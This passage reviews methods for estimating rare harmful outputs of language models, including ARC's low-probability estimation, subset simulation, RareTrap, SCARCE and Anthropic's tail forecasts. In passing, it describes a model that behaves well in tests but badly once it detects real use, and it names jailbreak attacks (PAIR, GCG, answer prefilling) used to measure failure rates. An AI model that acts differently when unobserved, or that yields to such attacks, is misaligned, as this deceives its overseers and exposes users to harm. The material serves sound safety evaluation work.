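5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of these combinations that would make the model output the target.

The n recorded vectors give n values of a and n values of b, which can be combined in n² ways. With n = 65,536, that is about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of plain samples used to measure the true rates. The method sorts the values of a and works out, for each b, which of them would be enough to produce the output. This avoids checking every combination, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to n.

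Suppose the model outputs the target token only if a and b are both unusually favourable, and each is that favourable for 1 input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.5 have a favourable a and about 6.5 have a favourable b, but probably none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43, or 1 in 100 million, produce the target token.

That answer is right if a and b are independent, as step 5 assumes. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so they could still be linked at the extremes. If 1% of the inputs with a favourable a also had a favourable b, the true rate would be 1 in a million and the estimate would be a hundred times too low. If the two never occurred together, the true rate would be zero.

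QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the outcome, which partly explains the choice of direction in step 3. If a alone decided whether the model output the target token, recombining would be no better than counting successes among the original inputs.

### The first ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

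r − ln(r) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the loss penalises underestimates more. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers first replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, which turns zero into b. They chose the constants a, b and c to make the loss small.

Both search methods beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference did hardly better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. This is probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models, according to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the paper. The results also varied considerably between input distributions.

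### Why ARC preferred the losing approach

ARC was nevertheless more interested in activation methods, because a search may find no triggering input even when one exists. The post gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but one can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the bits as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

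The safety concern is that a model might behave well in tests and badly when it detects that it is in real use. Testers might be unable to construct the evidence of real use that would trigger the bad behavior. ARC proposes defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. ARC's earlier theory post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, proposed methods that don't evaluate the model on concrete inputs.

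In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the main reason to study rates as low as 1 in a billion on artificial inputs is that such rates can rise a lot when the inputs change. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated rate. With a search method, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An activation method might reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

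The experiment did not support this preference. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who refers to ARC's programme as "our agenda" calls the paper a negative result for it, because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but not a conclusive one. In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

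### A second evaluation reverses the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The adjustment also hides how often a search finds nothing, because it replaces estimates of zero with a sensible small number.

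Their replacement loss stays finite at zero. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

∫ |t − P| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

with t running from the smaller of P and E to the larger. The tiny constant ε prevents an infinite result. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error: at 1.5 they cost about the same, and at higher values underestimates cost more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu then multiply by P^(α−2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten costs about the same for a token with a rate of 1 in a billion as for one with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

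They also introduce a new activation method, GA-AMLS, which fits a distribution to 65,536 recorded activation vectors and starts with 2,000 of them. In each round, it keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, copies them to bring the number back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would put a copy below the cutoff for that 40%. It stops when enough vectors produce the target, then estimates the rate by multiplying together the shares that survived each round. Estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

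The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions with α = 1.5.

| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 455.9 | 225.3 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 layers | 453.0 | 443.0 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 layers | 380.2 | 706.7 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

QLD now beats both search methods on every model. The search methods' losses are so large mainly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and a larger ε would reduce the penalty for those zeros. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by correcting an error in its published code, which had rejected some valid solutions in the search for the shortest vector. The reversal therefore has at least two causes, the scoring and the corrected code, and the original ranking is no longer good evidence that searching works better than extrapolating.

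None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. At α = 1.5 and with a negligible ε, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m has a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), which is 3 for a factor of 10, 16 for 100 and 59 for 1,000. The best loss in the table, 17.3, is what a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. The average weights the worst tokens heavily, so a typical estimate may be much closer.

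With α = 2, QLD also has a lower loss than GA-AMLS, at 7.9 versus 670 on the one-layer model. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and this loss penalizes high estimates only lightly. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but far too low for some tokens. A developer worried about missing a danger might reasonably choose QLD, but its lower loss here doesn't make it more accurate overall.

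GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and is 3 to 7 times slower than the search methods, so the methods were not compared using equal amounts of computation.

### How far to trust the new results

GA-AMLS depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common. They tested this choice on twelve tokens for the hexadecimal inputs, the hardest of the eight input distributions. With their usual setting, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% when they used an ordinary bell curve. The choice made little difference on two easier input distributions. A developer who didn't know the true rates would have trouble telling whether the choice mattered for their inputs.

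Activation methods can also count vectors that no real input would produce. Fitting the distribution to recorded vectors makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The measured rates used as ground truth are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion should appear about 4.3 times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%. At 1 in 100 million, the error is 15%. The choice of tokens also adds a bias, because a token has to appear at least five times to enter the test. A token with a true rate of 1 in 2 billion has about a 7% chance of appearing that often. If it does, its measured rate is more than twice its true rate, so a correct estimate would look too low.

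When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. Its advantage is clearest for rare tokens whose rates are still fairly reliable. GA-AMLS had the lower loss on all three models for tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times, but QLD was better on the two larger models for tokens that appeared more than 2,000 times.

### Faster searches and a larger model

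In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed for the MHIS random walk. MHIS runs the full model on every proposed change, including many it then rejects. Their version first screens each proposal with a quick gradient-based test and discards the unpromising ones. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy, and running time also fell on the two- and four-layer models.

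Cao and colleagues then tried GPT-2, where both versions gave estimates far from the true rates. They suspect that, with 65,536 runs of the model, the walk rarely reaches inputs that trigger a token with a rate near 1 in a billion, which would make the estimates too low. A 16% saving wouldn't fix that. Because GPT-2 is so small, these results are a bad sign for using the same search on a modern chatbot.

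### From one token to a harmful passage

ARC acknowledges that a single dangerous token is an unrealistic target, because a developer could block it with a filter. The outputs that matter are long answers or sequences of actions. In principle, a developer can convert a question about a long output into one about a single token. For example, to estimate how often a model writes buggy code, a developer could ask GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and treat a final "YES" as the rare token.

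This makes the definition fit, but estimation is still difficult. ITGIS and MHIS rely on the gradient of the target token's logit, and greedy decoding breaks that gradient at every token the model writes. A slight change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same, but occasionally changes it and everything after it. QLD doesn't need gradients through the whole passage, so it could still record the judge's last activation vector. But nobody knows whether the two parts of that vector would be close enough to independent, and the judge's mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

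Searching over passages is also harder because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a rare event in a long answer often depends on the whole answer, so a proposal has to change many token choices in a coordinated way. ITGIS changes each position separately, which is already a weakness on short inputs.

Other methods work with whole answers but need more computation. Parulekar and Liu describe one by Dorman and colleagues that takes a random walk through complete answers, which requires generating text repeatedly. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity only to decide which unfinished answers to continue. Unlike a wrong independence assumption in QLD, a misleading signal in their method wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate.

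ITGIS requires the tokens in an input to be independent, and in real queries they aren't. QLD and Gaussian Logit Difference can take inputs from any source, so a developer could apply them to queries from real users or from a model that imitates users. This would estimate the rate for those queries under greedy decoding, but a chatbot that samples its answers could have a different rate.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that GA-AMLS could supply query-level probabilities for forecasting deployment risk. The method does not currently measure these, because it averages over inputs rather than over sampled answers to one query. With one fixed query and greedy decoding, nothing is random, so P(t) can only be 0 or 1.

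## Reliability engineering's nested events applied to language models

GA-AMLS, which estimates a rare token's rate by multiplying the shares of vectors that survive each round, is a new method in an old family. Structural engineers use simulated earthquakes to estimate the probability that a building will fail, but each simulation is slow and a well-designed building survives nearly all of them. In 2001 Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation, a method in the same family that can estimate such small probabilities from a few thousand simulations.

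### How subset simulation works

The method expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates this with coin flips. The chance of 17 heads in a row is about 1 in 131,000, too low to measure in a few thousand attempts. But if every flip so far has come up heads, the chance that the next one does too is 1/2, which is easy to measure. Multiplying 17 of these halves together gives the chance of the full run.

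For a building, the engineer needs a severity score, such as how far the roof moves sideways. The building fails if the roof moves further than a set limit. The inputs are random numbers that describe the loads and the materials, often about 1,000 of them. With 1,000 samples per level, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 random sets of inputs, simulate the building for each, and rank the results by roof movement.
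2. Set a threshold that only the worst 100 exceed. The chance of exceeding it is about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 cases to produce 900 more that also exceed the threshold.
4. Rank these 1,000 cases, set a higher threshold that only the worst 100 exceed, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the current 1,000 cases exceed the real limit. Multiply the factors of 0.1 by the share that do.

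The third step uses Markov chains, random walks in which each position depends only on the one before. One chain starts from each of the 100 cases and takes nine steps. At each step, the procedure nudges every input number and usually rejects nudges towards much less probable values. It then simulates the building. If the roof moves less than the threshold, the chain stays where it was and counts its old position again. In the long run, the chains visit cases in the same proportions as if the engineer had drawn millions of cases at random and discarded those below the threshold.

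Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 takes five levels, each reached with probability 0.1 from the one before. The first level needs 1,000 simulations and the other four need 900 new ones each, for a total of 4,600. Plain sampling with 4,600 simulations would have a more than 95% chance of finding no failures.

If all the samples were independent, the squared relative errors of the five factors would add up:

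relative error = √(5 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 21%

Getting down to 10% would take 4,500 samples per level, or about 20,700 simulations. Plain sampling would need 10 million.

The real error is larger than it would be with independent samples, because each case in a chain resembles the one before it. If this similarity makes 1,000 chain samples only as informative as 250 independent ones, the relative error rises from 21% to about 39%. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), subset simulation is about 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at a probability of 1 in a million. With independent samples, the factor would be more than 3,000.

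Small nudges produce near copies, while large ones often land below the threshold and leave the chain where it was. Zuev recommends a nudge size that keeps 30% to 50% of new cases above the threshold. He tested the method on a simple problem with a known answer of 1 in 10 billion and estimated 1.58 in 10 billion from 9,100 samples.

Subset simulation can also miss whole types of failure. Suppose a building can collapse by swaying too far or because of a hidden crack that causes no sway until it gives way. If we ranked cases by sway, the first threshold would discard nearly all those with a crack. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that sampling methods often explore too narrowly when a system can fail in several separate ways. The less safe copies used for importance sampling have the same weakness.

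### Why language models resist the method

Subset simulation needs inputs that can be changed slightly and a score that shows which harmless cases came closest to failing. An engineer can make a tremor 1% stronger, but words don't vary continuously, and replacing one can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

It is also hard to find a score that measures how close an answer came to being harmful. A roof that moved 40 centimetres came closer to a 50-centimetre limit than one that moved 10, but two refusals usually look equally safe. If 999 of 1,000 answers are refusals that all score zero, the "worst" 100 are one harmful answer and 99 refusals picked arbitrarily. The StrongREJECT classifier that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores, so it would often produce such ties. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SCARCE* that jailbreaks have no natural severity score.

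Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS avoids both problems by using activations, which vary continuously, and scoring them with the target token's logit. This score works for a single token, but a harmful answer has no single logit.

Four studies from 2026 examine rare behaviour in longer answers, but only Wang and colleagues measured harmful content. The other three measured stand-ins for it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues) scored answers by length and repetition. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues) scored them by readability and probability. Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

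### RareTrap: turning random numbers into prompts

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation almost unchanged. Their method, RareTrap, starts with 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a prompt using a "surrogate", a language model that may be unrelated to the one under test. Every language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, RareTrap turns the 200 numbers into a point among the surrogate's embeddings and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. The Markov chains can then make small changes to the 200 numbers, just as they would to numbers describing an earthquake.

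RareTrap needs only the tested model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial chatbots. The drawback is that its prompts are strings of tokens picked by geometry, not sentences a user would write.

The researchers chose two behaviours that come with a graded score, excessive length and repetition. An answer fails on length if it reaches 20,000 tokens. To score repetition, they calculate the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the answer that are distinct, multiply the three shares together and subtract the product from 1. An answer fails at a score of 0.99, which it would reach if only about a fifth of the sequences of each length were distinct. Both behaviours waste computing power, but neither is harmful content.

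In the test of Nemotron Nano 9B, a small model from Nvidia, a tenth of the first 1,000 answers were longer than 637 tokens. Among prompts whose answers passed that threshold, a tenth led to more than 1,267 tokens. Among those that passed 1,267, about 93% went on to reach 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, based on 2,800 runs.

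The table gives the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer for eight open models. In the middle column, each model served as its own surrogate. In the last column, the small model Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate for all of them.

| Model tested | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
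| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The estimates above 10% took 200 runs, because failures were common enough to count directly. The others took 1,900 or 2,800. The lowest estimate for any open model, 0.041% for repetition by Qwen3-14B, took 3,700 runs.

Eshra and colleagues say that changing the surrogate alters an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest change in their results is 59-fold, for Nemotron Nano 9B. The formula that turns numbers into prompts also matters. That model's median answer was 592 tokens long with the simpler formula they tried and 20,003 tokens, the cutoff, with their own. They therefore describe the probabilities as reference measures and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

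Using the same surrogate for every model makes comparisons fairer, though the size of the difference between models still depends on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues tested two newer models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, using the same two surrogates for both. Qwen was 55 times as likely as Nemotron to write 20,000 tokens with one surrogate and 13 times as likely with the other.

They also tested two commercial models from early 2026, with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B.

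| Model and reasoning effort | Answer length that counts as a failure | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |

The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude aren't directly comparable because their reasoning settings differ. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the estimate for Claude applies to the model and the filter together.

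The nested levels help much more with Claude than with GPT-5.4. At a failure probability of 0.034%, plain sampling with 3,700 runs would produce about one failure and have a relative error of about 90%, compared with an ideal error of about 17% for subset simulation. For GPT-5.4, the errors with 1,900 runs would be about 20% for plain sampling and 13% for subset simulation, so plain sampling would have done nearly as well.

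Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four cases, two for each behaviour. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that check. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates. Ties can arise because different random numbers can produce the same prompt and different answers can have the same length, and then no threshold separates exactly a tenth of the answers.

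### SCARCE: scoring closeness to a jailbreak

RareTrap solves the problem of discrete text but relies on behaviours that are easy to grade. Wang and colleagues try to build a graded score for harmful answers from Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard's verdict is nearly binary in practice, but its internal activations vary continuously, and the activations for answers that resemble jailbreaks tend to lie in a different region from those for ordinary answers.

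They compress Llama Guard's activity on each answer into 64 numbers and find the direction in which answers vary most. An answer's position along this direction is its score. The threshold for the last level is a score that about a quarter of known jailbreaks exceed. Subset simulation estimates how often answers pass that threshold, and a correction turns the result into a jailbreak rate:

P(jailbreak) = P(score above threshold) × precision/recall

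Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. If 1 answer in 10,000 scores high, precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.25, the estimated jailbreak rate is 3.6 in 10,000. A jailbreak here is any answer that Llama Guard rates as more than 80% likely to be unsafe, so any mistakes Llama Guard makes carry over into the estimate.

The test used 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. An attacking model put each one to Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns, using an attack called PAIR that keeps rewording the request. It succeeded in roughly 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn. These aren't rare events. They become rare because Wang and colleagues assume that only a fraction η of users are attackers and that everyone else gets no harmful answers:

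P(jailbreak among all users) ≈ η × P(jailbreak under attack)

If one in 1,000 users is an attacker and attacks succeed 10% of the time, the estimated rate of harmful output is 1 in 10,000. This estimate is proportional to η, the assumed share of attackers, so if the true share is ten times higher, the true rate is also ten times higher.

For values of η from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%. But the references came from a limited number of conversations, and their own 95% margins of error averaged ±27.9%. The estimates therefore agree well with the references, but this doesn't establish that they are within 2.6% of the true values.

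The method saves little in this test. Wang and colleagues calculated the reference values by counting jailbreaks in the labelled conversations and multiplying by η. Anyone with enough labelled jailbreaks to measure recall could do the same without subset simulation.

The choice of score matters far more than the number of samples. Wang and colleagues tried six types of score, and the average errors ranged from 2.6% to about 4,000%. One score that had worked well for images gave estimates of about 70% of the reference value with either 20,000 or 500,000 samples. Wang and colleagues propose a statistic for choosing a score when no reference is available. It ranked the six types roughly in order of accuracy, but six types is a small sample.

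The main scoring error is to rate a few ordinary answers as dangerous. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and 2% of answers to attackers score above the threshold, compared with 0.002% of answers to everyone else. Ordinary users would then account for half of the high scores, and the estimated jailbreak rate would be twice the true one.

A new kind of attack also requires a new correction. When Wang and colleagues switched from PAIR to GCG-style jailbreaks, the old correction made the estimate about 42% too low. Recalculating precision and recall reduced the error to 2.93%, but that requires labelled examples of the new attack, which a developer wouldn't have for an undiscovered one.

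Under the paper's assumptions, SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that there is at most a 5% chance its estimate is at least 20 times the true rate. This amounts to a lower limit on the true rate, but it doesn't provide the upper limit that a developer worried about harm needs.

### Rewriting the end of an answer

Dorman and colleagues handle discrete text by having the model make the changes. They use transition path sampling, a method from chemistry and physics. It starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random token and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the score. Because the model writes every version, the text stays close to what it might produce in practice.

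Their method replaces strict thresholds with a steadily stronger preference for extreme scores. If φ(x) is the score of answer x and p(x) its usual probability, the chain samples from

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ × φ(x))

At λ = 0, this is the model's usual distribution. A negative λ favours high scores, and a positive λ favours low scores. The researchers ran chains at ten negative and ten positive values of λ, combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the usual probabilities, much as in importance sampling.

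The prompt was fixed and the temperature was 1, so the method estimates the same type of probability as Angell and colleagues' query-level harm probability. The model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. Most results come from generating 100 tokens after one prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. One score was a readability index, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the reading age a text requires. Stories that were hard to read served as the unwanted output. The other score was the logarithm of the answer's probability.

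Each method generated about 400 million tokens per score. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million answers but few or none with extreme scores. Transition path sampling covered the whole range of scores and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower relative margins of error for rare scores. But no reference values exist for the rarest scores, and doubling the length of the chains changed some of those estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

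The samples also show how a stand-in score can mislead. Many of the stories rated hardest contained nonsense words rather than difficult prose. The model had repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times in these words, and the index counts long words as hard. If a developer scored danger with a similar stand-in, the chains might fill up with text that scores high without being dangerous.

Dorman and colleagues consider this a major issue for practical use. They say that when nearly all answers lack a property, as with harmful content, the method needs a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with that property. They suggest that the substitute could come from experts or from reward models, which score answers during a model's training.

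The method doesn't require a model's weights, but the tester does need a way to have the model continue a partial answer. The number of tokens required is a bigger obstacle. At 400 million tokens per request, testing all 313 StrongREJECT requests would take about 125 billion tokens.

### Learning which inputs cause failures

Kim and colleagues rely on a pattern in the failures instead of nested levels or a graded score. They took nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. The three models they tested answered nearly all versions correctly, and a few of the filled-in values caused most of the errors.

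For example, one problem gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water in a drink. When the number of cups was 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often converted cups into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. That value accounted for 86% of the model's failures on the problem. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

The researchers find such values with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose their steering settings. They start by filling each blank at random and then, over ten rounds, raise the probability of values that appear in failures. The resulting distribution is the proposal for importance sampling over problems. They draw between 10% and 50% of the final sample uniformly at random to limit the importance weights.

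For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. No other combination of model and problem had a reduction of more than about 17-fold. Across the 17 combinations tested with the largest number of votes, the median reduction was 4.6-fold, and one combination showed none.

A problem counts as failed only if the majority of up to 24 answers is wrong, but the researchers count each problem as one run however many answers it takes. To save computation, they drew these answers from a stored set of 16 to 40 per problem.

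The savings depend on this voting. A majority vote removes occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to find. The 156-fold saving came with 16 votes per problem, and with four votes the saving was only 1.06-fold. Chatbot users normally get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well in that case.

The more precise estimates separate models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem with 16 votes, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three are more than 99.9% accurate, yet the worst fails 2.4 times as often as the best. In a test of 1,000 versions of the problem, each model would most likely make no mistakes.

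These rates are still well above the "five nines" failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures to estimate reliably, and where they saw no failures, they report only an upper limit of about 5 in a million. The search starts from observed failures, so it can't begin until ordinary sampling has found some.

Applying the method to harmful content would require requests with a similar structure. A tester could write templates with blanks for the topic, the pretext and the language, and learn which combinations get past a model's refusals. The estimate would hold for requests made by filling in those templates at random, not for the mix that real users send.

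## Anthropic's forecasts from the worst queries in a small test

Even a small test gives some information about queries too rare to appear in it, because some of its queries come much closer to causing harm than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close the worst test queries come and extrapolate the trend to a deployment up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

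Anthropic measures the query-level harm probability, which it calls the elicitation probability. If two queries have harm probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, a tester who sends each query once will almost certainly get two harmless answers. The probabilities still differ by a factor of 100,000, and forecasters can use that difference.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each harm probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

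score = −log(−log p)

A probability can't exceed 1, so a straight line drawn through probabilities would eventually give impossible values. The score avoids this problem because it rises without limit as the probability approaches 1. It is −2.63 for a probability of 1 in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half.

Let S(x) be the share of queries that score above x. The method assumes that for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

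log S(x) = a × x + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S(x) to 1/n and solve for x:

−log n = a × x + b

x = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding harm probability is p = exp(−exp(−x)).

The paper's own derivation ends with log n − b, where the formula given here has log n + b. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because it doesn't follow from the previous line of the derivation and would produce forecasts that don't match even the queries used for the fit. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which later tested the method, gives the formula with the plus sign.

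Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, using least squares. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the 1-in-1,000 level and the tenth highest represents the 1-in-100 level. The ten points therefore span a factor of ten in rarity, however large the test is.

Suppose the line passes through a harm probability of 0.000001 at the 1-in-100 level and 0.0001 at the 1-in-1,000 level. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a third of its current value.

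| Queries | −log p | Harm probability that one query in this many exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |

This is a power law because −log p is proportional to n^(1/a). It describes how the worst query gets worse as users send more queries, unlike the best-of-N power law, which describes how many requests an attacker can get the model to comply with by trying repeatedly.

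### Why the line might be straight

The argument comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is about the largest of n independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, the shape belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β) and the constants μ and β set the location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny, so the chance is almost equal to ε. Its logarithm is then about −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. The logarithm is also nearly linear for single scores, because the largest of n draws exceeds a very high x about n times as often as one draw does, and multiplying the chance by n shifts the line without changing its slope.

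The theorem doesn't determine which family applies. With a Fréchet tail, the highest scores would rise faster than the line, and with a Weibull tail they would level off at a maximum. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family because of an analogy with training. A language model's average −log p on ordinary text falls roughly as a power law in training compute. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is, like training, a kind of search, so −log p for the worst query might fall in a similar way, though the analogy doesn't prove that the line holds.

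A distribution can also belong to the Gumbel family and still have a curved tail at any practical sample size, as a bell curve does. The bell curve's 1-in-100 level is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and its 1-in-1,000 level is 3.09. A straight line through those points would put the 1-in-a-million level at 5.38, but the true figure is 4.75.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. They forecast the worst-query risk for n queries as the level that one query in n exceeds. In the example, that level is 0.065 for a million queries.

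Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose harm probability is above a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the researchers follow the line until it reaches the threshold and read off n. The forecast frequency is one in n. For a threshold of one half, the line in the example gives about one query in 2.4 billion.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when one answer is sampled for each of n queries. To estimate it, Anthropic's researchers draw n harm probabilities at random. They take the probabilities for ordinary queries from the test, and use the line for queries too rare to appear in the test. They then apply the first section's formula for the chance of at least one failure.

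The line implies a deployment rate, although Anthropic doesn't forecast one. Averaging the harm probabilities along the line in the example gives about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries. A million queries would have a 73% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though the worst query has a forecast harm probability of only 0.065. More than 90% of the average comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a rate calculated this way depends almost entirely on the extrapolation.

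### Tests with cheap stand-ins for harm

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed harm probabilities for many queries. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. They removed queries that already contained the answer.

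Sampling many answers to each query would have taken too much computation, so most tests use a stand-in for harm that takes one run of the model. One is the probability that the model gives a fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Another is the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. To exploit the keyword probability directly, an attacker would have to write the start of the model's answer, which some services allow.

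They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Stand-in | Test queries | Line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 47 | 235 |
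| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 100 to 1,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1,000 | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average in the table cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

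Larger tests improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, the two methods were about equally accurate with 100 test queries. With 1,000 test queries, the line was typically off by a factor of 19 and the baseline by a factor of 107. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten. However, each set of 100,000 queries can supply only one deployment of 90,000, so forecasts for the largest deployments have the fewest independent checks.

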